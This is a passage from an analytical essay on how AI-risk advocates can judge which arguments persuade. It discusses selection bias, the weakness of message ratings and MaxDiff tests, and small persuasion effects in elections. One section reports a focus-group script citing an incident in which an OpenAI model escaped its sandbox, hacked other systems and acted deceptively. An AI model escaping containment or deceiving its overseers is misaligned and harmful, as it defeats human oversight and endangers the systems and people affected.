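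People's responses to an argument also depend on how others in the conversation respond. In an experiment on eating habits in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), participants saw a second AI agent either accept or resist the persuader's view. When the agent accepted it, participants changed their own attitudes more if there had been an icebreaker beforehand. When the agent resisted after the same icebreaker, participants changed less than people who had no second agent with them. What listeners believe about the speaker's motives also matters. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade made it less persuasive on all 60 British policy issues in the study.

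If an advocate talks about extinction over dinner with friends and about misuse in formal meetings, the extinction argument benefits from the small talk, a friend nodding along and the lack of an obvious agenda. A volunteer reading the same argument from a script would have none of these advantages.

Advocates also choose arguments to suit the listener, which can make one argument look much more persuasive than another that is equally good. Suppose arguments A and B each persuade half of open-minded listeners and a tenth of closed-minded ones. If 80% of the people who hear A are open-minded and 80% of those who hear B are closed-minded, A will succeed in 42% of conversations and B in 18%.

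Choosing arguments well may still be worthwhile. *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values* (2026) examines a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and award a "delta" to replies that change it. Replies were more likely to persuade when the two sides expressed similar values. The study counts only changes of mind that people acknowledged, and it is observational, so the match in values may not have caused the persuasion. If it did, an argument that persuades one person may work mainly on people with similar values, and its success would be little help to a campaign that has to print one leaflet for everyone.

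Finally, advocates' own experience can mislead them about which arguments persuade other people. People who campaign about AI risk became advocates because something they heard worked on them. In the terms of the formula, they took part because their own $\tau$ was large. Asking other advocates doesn't help, since the same is true of them. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) make this point in a footnote in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, where they describe their own community as unusual in having been moved by "early warnings of mortal danger". They also suggest that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with such warnings, which is a much stronger claim and doesn't follow from advocates being unusual. Still, an advocate who wants to recruit more people like the existing advocates could reasonably start with what persuaded them.

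### An hour at Harvard

Selection and demand effects both make the results of Kestin and Soares's survey at a Harvard book event harder to interpret. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Of the around 180 people who attended, 129 answered the survey beforehand and 113 afterwards, and the before and after answers could be matched for 89.

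The median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%, which sounds dramatic, but attendees had to choose among seven ranges and the median moved up by one of them. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 moved up, 6 moved down and 54 gave the same answer as before. The change depended on how much they had already heard about the subject:

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change (percentage points) |
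|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(One more person had heard nothing about it. The "experts" rated themselves, and their fall comes from two people.)

There was no control group, but this matters less than usual. Hardly any news can have reached the audience in an hour, so something about the evening probably caused the rise. It could have been the arguments, the speaker or a demand effect, which the survey's anonymity would reduce but not remove. Kestin and Soares point out that people who raised their probability also tended to become more confident, and take this as a sign that they had changed their beliefs. But people who had only come to like the speaker might also give higher answers to both questions. Soares was reporting on an event about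 his own book, so it would be useful for somebody else to repeat the exercise, though this is no reason to doubt the numbers.

Attendees were unusual. Before the talk, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If they had all kept their original answers, the average rise would have been about 4 points instead of 6.

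The direction in which selection distorts the result is less obvious. Newcomers moved most, and only 16 of the 89 had heard little or nothing before, so an audience of newcomers might move more than this one did. But these newcomers had chosen to come, and those who would rather stay at home may be harder to move. A researcher can reweight the results for familiarity, which the survey asked about (though only after the event, when people may have revised their idea of how much they had known), but not for willingness to be persuaded, which it did not measure. Andrews and Oster warn that adjusting for measured traits is enough only if unmeasured traits don't affect both who takes part and how much they change.

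The event is decent evidence that an hour of argument and discussion can raise interested people's stated p(doom), at least until the event ends. It provides no evidence about which argument to use, because everyone heard the same ones.

### When the advocate's ranking is right anyway

If an argument affects everyone about equally, the covariance is zero and it doesn't matter who turns up. This may be closer to the truth than the example of arguments A and B suggests. Graham and Coppock cite research in which different kinds of people mostly moved in the same direction when they saw the same evidence, so the 70% who dropped by 2 points are the least realistic part of the example. People who avoid a message may also still be affected by it. *Persuading the Enemy* (de Benedictis-Kessner, Baum and colleagues, 2019) combined people's own choices of media with random assignment and found that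 partisan media could polarize both their regular audience and people who would not otherwise have consumed them.

Conversations can still give the wrong ranking when an argument moves everyone in the same direction, if it moves some people more than others. Suppose argument A moves the receptive 30% up by 8 points and everyone else up by half a point, and annoys nobody. Its true average gain is 2.75 points, still below B's 3, but among the people who stay to talk it appears to be 5.2.

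Selection is also harmless when the people who talk are the people the advocate wants to persuade. For example, ControlAI briefs lawmakers who agree to a meeting. If it only wants to know what to say in the next such meeting, it needs the average response among those lawmakers, not among the public. The other distortions remain, since these lawmakers can also be polite about arguments that didn't persuade them.

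An advocate who only wants to rank arguments can tolerate some bias, too, if it is about the same for each one. If self-selection adds 4 points to every argument, the best one still comes first. The original example is a problem because self-selection adds 4 points to A and nothing to B. Divisive arguments gain most from a self-selected audience, so advocates should be most suspicious of an argument that some people love.

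### Why more conversations may not help

More experience reduces only the error due to chance, so it makes the advocate from the beginning of this section more consistently wrong. Even if such advocates could see each person's true change, only about 12% would correctly rank B first after ten conversations using argument A, because they happened to meet enough unreceptive people. After forty conversations, fewer than 1% would.

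If the advocate works harder and doubles everyone's chance of talking, to 80% for receptive people and 20% for the rest, the bias stays at 4 points because the covariance and the share who take part both double in the formula.

Surveys show this on a large scale, because their estimates can sometimes be checked later against the true figure. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, examined a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week. By May 2021 it overestimated the share of American adults with a first COVID-19 vaccination by 17 percentage points. In April it was no more accurate than a random sample of ten people would have been. A poll with about 1,000 responses and more careful recruitment had the official figure within its margin of error in 10 of 11 waves. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent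 Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, compared a large survey, before its final weighting, with the 2024 presidential result. Vermont's 85 respondents gave an estimate of Donald Trump's vote share about as accurate as 12 randomly chosen people would have given, and the 4,222 in Texas were only as accurate as about 19.

These are errors in measuring opinions, not persuasive effects, but the algebra is the same. Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who belong to the research group behind the Facebook survey, objected in *Big data, big problems* that Bradley and colleagues had judged the survey only on how well it estimated a population average. They said it performed well at its stated purpose, which was to compare places, times and groups. The objection is fair, and it is relevant here because ranking arguments is also a comparison. When the survey was used to rank states by vaccination,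 its agreement with the official order was only 0.31 in March 2021 but 0.78 in May, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A biased sample can therefore produce a good ranking, but the survey's users needed official figures to know which month's ranking to trust.

Advocates have no official figures for persuasion, but they can change whom they talk to. If 80% of receptive people still talk to the advocate, and the advocate raises the share of reluctant people who do so from 20% to 60%, A's apparent gain falls from 5.6 points to about 2.4, and B comes out ahead. An advocate would learn more from a few conversations with reluctant people than from another hundred with receptive ones.

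## Studies that ask people which messages they find persuasive

Survey companies can reach many of the reluctant people whom advocates never get to talk to, because someone with no interest in AI is much more likely to fill in a paid survey about it than to discuss it for an hour. Unlike conversations, surveys can also show everyone the same words, without a friendly advocate in the room. But many message tests ask people how persuasive they find each message, and their answers are a poor guide to which messages persuade them.

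### How message tests work

In a focus group, a moderator discusses messages with a small number of people, which is a good way to find out why a message fails. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a script with the claim that AI is making people dumber. The claim was poorly received because people who used AI didn't think it was making *them* dumber, a reason that a score could not have shown. But one confident participant can sway the rest of the group.

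In a dial test, focus group participants turn a dial up or down while they listen to a script. Researchers average the dial readings moment by moment to see which sentences the audience likes or dislikes. These readings may not show which sentences persuade people, because a listener may turn the dial up for something they have always believed, or down for an unwelcome claim that will still bother them a week later.

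Rating scales are easier to use with large samples. People read a message and say how convincing it is, perhaps from 1 to 9. Some people give almost everything an 8 while others rarely go above a 5, and the messages' average ratings can end up close together.

In MaxDiff (maximum difference scaling), respondents see a few messages at a time, pick the most and the least compelling, and repeat this with other sets. NYU Stern (2025) used it to compare 30 to 35 messages for each of seven well-known brands and gave every message an "appeal score".

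A simple way to score such choices is to subtract the share of people who pick a message as worst from the share who pick it as best. *Perceived effectiveness of text-based tobacco control messages among Chinese young people* does this for anti-smoking messages, with 147 respondents. A warning about several kinds of cancer scored highest, at 0.285, because 29.9% thought it the most effective and 1.4% the least. The score can hide disagreement about a message. A plea for a smoke-free campus and a warning about nicotine addiction scored almost the same (0.068 and 0.061), but the plea divided people more. It was the most effective message for 14.3% and the least effective for 7.5%, compared with 7.5% and 1.4% for the warning.

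Focus groups, dials, rating scales and MaxDiff all measure perceived persuasiveness, which is how convincing people say a message is. *Perceived communication effectiveness in implementation strategies* defines it as an estimate of how favourably recipients will judge a message's persuasive potential. A message can score well without changing anyone's mind, since people like the imaginary Carla can praise an argument because they already agreed with it. In an experiment by the research group AI Impacts, people even found the control argument compelling, though it wasn't meant to persuade them.

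### Jobs first, extinction last

A MaxDiff test is the main direct evidence behind the Seismic Foundation's advice to campaign on everyday harms from AI instead of extinction. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans to find out which messages would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The test used 18 messages of about the same length, three on each of six themes. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each showing four messages chosen at random.

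| Theme | Overall result | Where it did relatively well |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest | People aged 65 and over with adult children |
| Children | High, and the most consistent across its three messages | The same older group, and women |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest | Trump voters and the oldest respondents |
| Inequality | Often picked as least persuasive | Ages 25 to 34 |
| Mental health | Often picked as least persuasive | Ages 35 to 44 |
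| Existential risk | Lowest | Ages 18 to 24, who put it fourth of six |

Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups. This is unlikely to be due to chance, because every respondent saw 60 messages, counting repeats, so each of the 18 messages appeared about 3,500 times. The survey also had demographic quotas, and Trippenbach and colleagues weighted the answers by age, education, 2024 vote and other traits. The survey is good evidence that Americans who had to choose in October 2025 preferred these messages about jobs to these messages about extinction.

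The paper presents the results under the heading "Experimental validation", which suggests more than the study tested. The study grouped the messages at random, but it had no group that saw no message and none that saw only messages about jobs. Respondents judged the messages against each other, and the study did not measure how any message affected them.

MaxDiff scores also only compare the messages with each other. Each answer counts for one message and against another, so the scores average zero. They could be identical whether all 18 messages doubled people's willingness to sign a petition, had no effect on it, or reduced it. The scores could also rank the messages in the wrong order of persuasiveness. People who already worry about their jobs, and would sign anyway, may choose the jobs messages because they agree with them. A message about extinction could lose to those messages in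 nearly every set and still persuade more new people to sign. It could also persuade very few, and the test can't distinguish these cases.

Respondents were also predicting their own behaviour, and Seismic's focus groups give reason to doubt those predictions. Participants cared deeply about jobs, but they rarely connected the threat to their own job with political action and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Theusch, the truck driver who feared self-driving trucks, would probably have picked the jobs messages too, even though he saw nothing he could do about the trucks.

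Three messages are a small sample of a theme. The mental health average was low largely because of one message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme's average was zero, the midpoint. Better or worse messages about extinction could also have changed that theme's score. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they could compare only a few messages, but still conclude that the theme matters more than how a message presents it.

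MaxDiff is still an understandable choice because it gets a lot of information from each respondent, which let Seismic measure preferences precisely with 1,063 people. Suppose Seismic had instead shown each person one of the 18 messages, or none, and then offered everyone a petition. Each of the 19 groups would have had about 56 people. If about half of them signed, the margin of error on the difference between any two groups would have been more than 18 percentage points either way, so Seismic would have had only a very rough measure of persuasion.

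### An escaped model and a new script

Engagious' dial tests were more encouraging for messages about catastrophe. The firm ran two rounds, in late July and in August 2026, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Its script began with problems people already worried about, such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, to earn credibility before raising the stranger, catastrophic risks. It ended with proposals for regulation.

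In July, the case for worrying about catastrophe was that Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned about it, and this didn't convince conservatives. In August, Engagious replaced these warnings with an account of the "Hugging Face incident", in which an OpenAI model escaped its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it), hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Participants no longer saw catastrophic risks as implausible fearmongering, and the firm reports a "sizable persuasive effect".

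The comparison can't show that a real event persuades people better than a chief executive's warning, plausible as that is, because the August script differed in other ways. It admitted that the risks sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanizing, which scored much better. The news had also changed, because the full extent of the incident came to light between the two rounds. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, so coverage of it probably explains little of the difference. But a few weeks of other AI news could have made people more receptive, or the handful of focus groups could have included a more receptive mix of people the second time. Engagious could have separated these explanations by playing both scripts in the same week to randomly assigned groups, with the incident as the only difference between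 the scripts.

The groups also raised objections that a ranking of messages would not have shown, and advocates can prepare answers to all of them. Conservatives were more willing to accept specific rules than "more regulation", because they mistrusted bureaucracy. Some conservative men worried that nothing would bind China if the United States restrained itself, and most of these men supported a binding international agreement. Some liberals liked the rules but expected companies to ignore them. One woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?"

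Engagious and Seismic tested very different things, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether catastrophe is worth mentioning. Seismic's respondents compared short, isolated statements, many months before the incident came to light. Engagious' participants heard a whole script that started with familiar problems and included an example. A sentence about extinction could do badly alone but well as the third part of a longer argument. Neither study shows what people believed a week later.

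### Liking, agreeing and feeling moved

The finding that machine learning researchers prefer technical texts by other machine learning researchers comes from a small study of this kind. In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (Gates, 2022), Gates and Collin Burns gave introductory texts on AI safety to 28 researchers, picked at random from those with papers at three leading conferences. The researchers said how much they liked and agreed with each text, among other things.

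These results are useful for choosing an essay to email to a professor, but readers' agreement with a text doesn't necessarily show that it persuaded them. One reader of the results pointed out that an essay by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt makes no explicit claim about existential risk and barely mentions alignment, so readers may find little to object to. A text that argues for something its readers don't yet believe will usually get less agreement than one that doesn't, even if it changes more minds.

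A larger sample doesn't solve the problem. In *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed almost 6,200 Americans to find out which messages about AI they found most compelling. They showed people anonymous quotations and asked whether they agreed. Pope Leo XIV's statement that people who build AI must "cultivate moral discernment" got the most agreement, at 60%. Senator Josh Hawley's claim that AI works against "the working man" got 44%, and the investor Marc Andreessen's claim that developing AI is a moral obligation got 32%. These results are informative about what voters think, but hardly anyone is against moral discernment, and a person can endorse it without becoming any more or less worried about AI.

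Asking people directly whether a text changed them seems like an improvement. Wilson, in *Effective AI Outreach*, did this with 100 Americans, 20 of them friends and family and 80 recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Chance decided which of four texts each person read:

- a summary of experts' concerns
- an explanation of how an AI system might take its goals too literally and pursue dangerous means to them
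- an analogy for superintelligence involving an eight-year-old
- a story in which people gradually lose control of AI

Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks, including 52% who said they were moderately or much more concerned. People had spent about three minutes on the whole survey, so Wilson concludes that public concern is easy to influence.

The survey was likely to produce that conclusion. Wilson asked, "Has this reading impacted your concern", and offered one answer for less concern, one for no change and three for more. Respondents who wanted to give the answer they thought the researcher hoped for had three to choose from. Even those who answered sincerely had to estimate how much the reading had changed their concern, and Graham and Coppock found that people are bad at such estimates. Wilson also had no comparison group that read nothing or read about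 an unrelated topic, so we can't tell how many people would have reported more concern anyway.

The comparison between the four texts is fairer because readers were randomly assigned to them. On a scale from −1 (less concerned) to 3 (much more concerned), the story averaged 1.88 and the explanation about goals had the lowest average, 1.24. That gap of 0.64 could easily be due to chance, because it is the widest of six possible gaps and its margin of error is about 0.6 with 25 readers per text. Wilson's own test found no significant difference between the texts. If the story's lead is real, length could explain some of it, since people spent more than four minutes on the survey with the story and about a minute and a half on the one with the experts.

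Wilson also reports an "effect size" of 0.228 and takes it to mean that the texts had a moderate impact on concern. But this statistic (Cohen's $f$) measures how much the four groups differed from one another, so it would be zero if all four texts had raised concern by the same large amount.

Wilson chose the texts from writings that had been useful in discussions with sceptics. This is a sensible way to find candidates, and the pilot would be a reasonable first step towards an experiment with more readers and a control group.

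### How often the higher-rated message is better

In a 2018 review, Daniel O'Keefe, who studies persuasive messages, tested whether the messages people rate as more persuasive also change people more. He examined 151 pairs of messages for which researchers had both ratings and measured effects. The higher-rated message was more effective in 58% of pairs, a share researchers call pairwise accuracy. The difference from the 50% expected from guessing was not statistically significant.

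People who defend ratings have usually cited a different number, a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitudes. Dillard, Weber and Vail (2007) found this by combining 40 results in *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, and took it as proof that ratings are valuable for choosing messages.

O'Keefe objects that this correlation compares people, while a campaigner needs one that compares messages. The two can even have opposite signs. Imagine six readers, three for each of two texts, and suppose we somehow knew each text's true effect on each reader:

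| Reader | Text | Rating (1–9) | Effect on concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jobs | 9 | +3 |
| 2 | Jobs | 7 | +2 |
| 3 | Jobs | 5 | +1 |
| 4 | Extinction | 8 | +4 |
| 5 | Extinction | 6 | +3 |
| 6 | Extinction | 4 | +2 |

Among readers of the same text, those who gave higher ratings always changed more, and the correlation across all six readers is 0.66. But the jobs text has a higher average rating than the other text (7 against 6) and a smaller average effect (2 against 3), so anyone who chose by ratings would choose the less effective text. O'Keefe calculated the correlation between messages' average ratings and their average effects in 35 studies, and the mean was −0.05, or practically zero.

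Ratings may therefore depend more on the person than on the message. In O'Keefe's example, a smoker who has already set a date for quitting will probably call an anti-smoking advertisement convincing and later quit, while a committed smoker will call it stupid and keep smoking. The ratings would then predict who quits even if the advertisement had no effect. Several studies fit this explanation. In one, people determined not to use marijuana rated advertisements against it more highly than users did.

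Other researchers have tried to show that ratings are part of how persuasion happens. *Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?* analyses responses to fear appeals, which try to frighten people into acting, and favours the view that finding a message effective leads to persuasion. Zhao, Delahanty and colleagues (2022), in *Perceived message effectiveness and campaign-targeted beliefs*, found that young people's ratings of tobacco prevention messages and their beliefs about tobacco influenced each other. Both findings could be true even if ratings can't be used to rank messages, for the reason the six readers illustrate. Davis and Duke replied to O'Keefe in 2018 that the success of public health campaigns supports using ratings to plan them. But a campaign's success shows only that its advertisements worked better than having none, and the rejected advertisements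 might have worked better.

O'Keefe's 58% probably understates the accuracy of ratings a little, because experiments are noisy too. Suppose the true difference between two messages is half the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of the experiment that compares them. Somebody who always knew the better message would then agree with the experiment only about 69% of the time. Mistakes also matter little when two messages are about equally good, and ratings may be much more accurate when the messages differ a great deal. The research on AI models and political action is an encouraging example, because people's average reports of how much they learned ranked whole conditions, and not just people, quite well by their effects on attitudes.

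At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, Pink, Stagnaro and colleagues picked messages by their ratings and then checked the choice in an experiment (*The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors*, 2023). They collected 56 short messages urging people to stay at home, 31 based on research and 25 taken from 600 suggestions by members of the public. Nearly 1,600 people rated how convincing the messages were. The top-rated message described health care workers risking their lives and asked readers to do their part. It scored about half a point higher than a standard public health message on a nine-point scale.

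The researchers then took four of the top-rated messages and randomly assigned 1,627 people to read one of them, the standard message or nothing. Compared with reading nothing, the standard message and three of the four top-rated messages significantly increased people's intentions to take precautions. The exception was the message about health care workers, which had the highest rating. Its estimated effect was about half that of the other three, though this difference may be due to chance. None of the four significantly outperformed the standard message, and none did so consistently in two further experiments.

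All of the top-rated messages in Pink and colleagues' study seemed to do at least some good. Choosing messages by their ratings may also have excluded some ineffective ones, but the experiments couldn't test this because they included no low-rated messages. None of the top-rated messages was reliably better than a plain description of the virus and what to do about it.

The ratings also depended on who gave them. The second round included only people who weren't following the guidelines closely, the group the campaign most needed to persuade. The five messages that had looked best overall all had a smaller lead over the standard message in that round than in the first. One, about how fast the virus spreads, had led by almost half a point in the first round and had no lead in the second. Some of this could be chance, but a message about AI risk could also lose its lead among people who aren't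 worried about AI.

Researchers who don't trust ratings may be able to randomly assign people to see different messages and compare the groups' attitudes afterwards, without measuring behaviour such as signing a petition. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, another review by O'Keefe, covers 317 studies and finds that the relative effects of messages were strikingly similar for attitudes, intentions and behaviour. But in the research on AI models and political action, the conversations that changed attitudes most were not reliably the ones that got people to act.

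## How large persuasion effects are and how well experts predict them

The best evidence on the size of persuasive effects comes from elections, because political campaigns have run far more randomized experiments on their messages than AI risk advocates have. A typical message changes people's views only a little, and a good message does only slightly better than a mediocre one. Partly because that difference is so small, even people who write political messages for a living can barely tell which ones will work best.

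### Small effects on voters

Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 existing field experiments with nine new ones. Campaigns mailed, phoned or visited randomly chosen voters during real elections. The best estimate of the effect on people's choice of candidate in a general election was zero in both the old and new experiments. The best guess for television and online advertising was also zero, though there was less evidence.

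Kalla and Broockman think the result occurred because voters in a general election already know each candidate's party and, by the last weeks, have heard nearly everything they care to remember. The other side's campaigning can't have cancelled the effects out, because an opponent would have had to know which voters were in the control group to answer the campaign's message only among the others.

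Their explanation fits the cases in which campaigns did persuade people. Contact many months before a general election often had an immediate effect, but it faded before election day. Contact also had meaningful effects in primaries and in votes on ballot measures, where people can't follow a party label. In general elections, lasting effects appeared only when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the opposing campaign worked unusually hard to find voters who might care.

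Survey experiments usually find that advertisements have small effects rather than none. In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign on 34,000 Americans. In each of 29 weeks, they randomly assigned people to watch either campaign advertisements or one for car insurance. On average, a campaign advertisement moved opinions of a candidate in the intended direction by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, a difference that could have been due to chance. Effects were similarly small for attack and positive advertisements, for Democrats and Republicans, and inside and outside the battleground states.

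The weekly results varied much more than that because each week's sample had only 1,000 or 2,000 people. The largest success was a gain of 0.43 points in the last week of the campaign, according to *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)*, and one advertisement in May appeared to backfire by nearly half a point. Coppock and his co-authors write that if journals had published only the statistically significant results, readers would have seen one big success and three failures, and would probably have invented theories about why the success was so persuasive. An advocate who remembers one very successful conversation and a few very bad ones could make much the same mistake.

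### The spread between messages

Good and bad advertisements could differ greatly in their effects even if the average effect is 0.7 points, but measuring those differences takes much more data than measuring the average. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) had enough data to measure them. It analysed 146 experiments that Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns had commissioned in 2018 and 2020 from Swayable, a company that tests advertisements. The experiments covered 617 advertisements and more than 500,000 people. The archive contains every experiment that met the researchers' criteria, so the campaigns could not withhold their failures or their best results.

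Some of the variation in the results of such experiments is only noise. If $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true effects (a measure of how widely they are spread), then roughly

$$\text{variance of the estimates} = \tau^2 + \text{average squared standard error}.$$

Suppose the estimated effects of a hundred advertisements have a standard deviation of 2 points, and each estimate has a standard error of 1.9 points. The true effects then have a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{2^2 - 1.9^2} \approx 0.6$ points, less than a third of that of the estimates.

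Hewitt and colleagues used a more careful version of this calculation to remove the noise, and got the figures in the second and third columns below. The last column, calculated separately, shows how often an experiment would rank the better of two advertisements first if 1,000 people watched each. It assumes the advertisements' true effects are one standard deviation apart, which is close to the typical gap between two picked at random.

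| Election | Average effect on vote choice (percentage points) | Spread of true effects (standard deviation) | How often the experiment picks the better advertisement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, below presidential level | 2.3 | 1.5 | 75% |
| 2020, below presidential level | 1.2 | 0.5 | 59% |
| 2020, presidential | 0.8 | 0.3 | 55% |

The experiment does so badly in 2020 because its own error is much larger than the gap it is looking for. If about half of the people would vote for the candidate anyway, the standard error of the difference between two groups of 1,000 is $50\sqrt{2/1000} \approx 2.2$ points, about seven times the 0.3-point gap between the presidential advertisements. To pick the better one 90% of the time, the experiment would need about 91,000 people per advertisement. (Researchers can reduce this number considerably by taking account of people's party and earlier opinions.)

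If a randomized experiment with 2,000 people is barely enough to rank two presidential advertisements, even an unbiased observer should not expect to rank them from a few dozen reactions.

The spread between advertisements still matters to a campaign. It was about half the average effect, so many advertisements are 50% better or worse than average, and over millions of viewers that difference could decide a close election. A spread of this size also explains why Coppock and his co-authors found little sign of differences between advertisements. Theirs may well have differed by a few tenths of a point, which would be hard to detect with 34,000 people spread over 49 advertisements.

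Hewitt and colleagues found little that effective campaign advertisements had in common. Research assistants recorded whether each advertisement was positive or negative, made people angry or enthusiastic, cited facts, and used ordinary people or politicians as messengers, among other features. These features came from academic theories and the beliefs of campaign professionals. In 39 tests, only one feature consistently predicted larger effects. "Pushier" advertisements improved opinions of the candidate more in both sets of 2020 races, but they didn't consistently win more votes, and the assistants had trouble agreeing on which advertisements were pushy. Features that seemed to help in 2018 often failed to help in 2020.

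General advice such as "tell a personal story" or "cite the experts" may work for some messages at some times, but a persuader who learned it in one campaign therefore has little reason to expect it to work in the next.

Effects are also small outside elections. Hewitt and colleagues cite a test of 22 messages encouraging flu vaccination, each of which had a positive effect of 1 to 3 percentage points. They also cite a review of 4,964 experiments on website design, in which the average change had almost no effect.

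Climate change is probably a closer comparison for AI risk than either, since both are large and somewhat abstract dangers. Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) tested the ten climate messaging strategies that researchers cite most on 13,544 Americans. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* reports that six of the ten changed several attitudes, by 1 to 4 points, and that the effects differed little between the parties. None of the ten increased donations to environmental causes, so popularity among researchers evidently did not guarantee that a strategy would work.

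### Why surveys give larger effects than real campaigns

The advertisements in Swayable's experiments moved votes by 0.8 to 2.3 points, while the best guess from field experiments on general elections is zero. Both results can be right, because a message has several advantages in a survey that it doesn't have in ordinary life.

The most obvious reason survey experiments can overstate persuasion is that participants pay more attention than they would at home. Coppock and his co-authors found that between 91% and 96% of people shown a campaign advertisement remembered seeing one. At home, many of them would have left the room or looked at their phones. Surveys also ask for people's opinions within minutes, before the effect has had time to fade or an opponent to reply. Demand effects may inflate the results a little more, and people who take online surveys may be easier to persuade than people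 who don't.

Hewitt and colleagues don't take the survey effects at face value either. For their calculations about real campaigns, they use an earlier estimate that television advertising costs about $200 for each net vote it wins. At that price, a Senate campaign that spent $5 million on television advertising would gain 25,000 votes. In a state with five million voters, that is half a percentage point, which is smaller than the effect of a single viewing in any of the three sets of survey experiments.

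Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) measured the effect of political advertisements on election results. Their advertisements appeared on screens more than 1.1 million times, in randomly chosen places. The effect on the Democratic vote share was small, and the estimate was precise enough to make a large effect unlikely.

An advocate choosing between two messages needs only their ranking to hold outside the survey, not the size of their effects. If two messages move people by 2 points and 1 point in a survey, and both effects shrink by nine tenths outside it, the first still has twice the effect. But if the first message is a shocking story that people soon forget, and the second is an explanation that they keep thinking about, the second could have the larger effect after a month. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that campaigns rely on the effects shrinking in proportion, and that they know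 of no direct test of this assumption.

In data that Hewitt and colleagues reanalysed, policy advertisements that did better in one test also tended to do better when retested six months later. This is some indirect evidence that the differences between messages are real and fairly stable, at least when people see the message again. It doesn't show how long the effect of one viewing lasts.

### Professionals and the public

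*Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people who write messages for a living can recognize a persuasive one, even if nobody can list its features.

The researchers collected 172 written messages that political professionals had used to support or oppose positions on 21 issues, including marijuana legalization, student debt and border security. They found the messages in sources such as advocacy groups' voter guides and prominent politicians' social media accounts. Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024) gives an example from the Marijuana Policy Project, which cited a Gallup poll in which 66% of Americans favoured legalizing marijuana for adults.

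To find out how well each message worked, the researchers randomly assigned 23,167 people to read messages on three of the issues or to join a control group that read none. They then asked everyone for their opinions on the issues and collected 67,215 answers.

The researchers then asked two groups to predict the effects:

- 1,524 practitioners from campaigns, polling firms and advocacy organisations, who made 22,763 predictions, or about 15 each. Of these practitioners, 91% said they were directly involved in developing messages.
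- 21,247 members of the public, who made 63,442 predictions, or about three each.

Practitioners and the public both predicted barely better than chance. The public greatly overestimated the messages' effects, while practitioners were more realistic. Once the researchers allowed for this difference, the practitioners' predictions were not meaningfully better than the public's. Highly experienced practitioners did no better than the rest, nor did self-described experts on the issue.

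The adjustment for the public's inflated expectations matters because a forecaster can predict the size of effects well but rank them wrongly. Suppose two messages have true effects of 1 and 2 points. A forecaster who predicts 2 and 1 has much smaller errors than one who predicts 8 and 9, but only the second would choose the more effective message. Practitioners seem to have learned from experience that persuasion is hard, but not which messages persuade best.

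One likely reason practitioners don't learn to predict persuasion better is that a campaign rarely finds out how a message did. It sees whether the candidate won and perhaps how the polls moved, but many other things affect both. An advocate has the same trouble after a conversation. According to Grow Progress' *How Well Do Political Practitioners Actually Persuade the Public?*, only 53% of the practitioners said they often used rigorous testing to guide their messages. The rest have years of practice but little feedback on their choices. Grow Progress sells such tests, so it has an interest in the subject.

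The practitioners also disagreed with one another. *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, by Stafford, takes this point from an interview with Broockman and notes that practitioners don't share even a mistaken conventional wisdom. An advocate who asks two experienced colleagues which argument works best should therefore expect different answers.

The study may be somewhat unfair to the practitioners for two reasons. The first is noise in the estimated effects. Each issue had about 3,200 answers, split among the control group and about eight messages, so each message may have had only a few hundred readers. As with O'Keefe's 58%, this noise can make every forecaster look worse. It also narrows the gap between good and bad forecasters, but it is unlikely to have hidden a large advantage for the most experienced practitioners, given how many predictions they made.

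The other reason is that professionals had already written, approved and published all 172 messages the researchers tested. The study therefore left out messages that a practitioner would have rejected immediately as confusing, insulting or off topic. Swayable's archive has the same gap, since it includes only advertisements that campaigns thought were worth producing. Experienced practitioners may be good at rejecting the worst messages but unable to rank the rest.

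Practitioners may also be good at getting people outside a survey to read a message in the first place. The study didn't measure that skill, because the survey showed participants the messages.

### How often a forecaster picks the better of two messages

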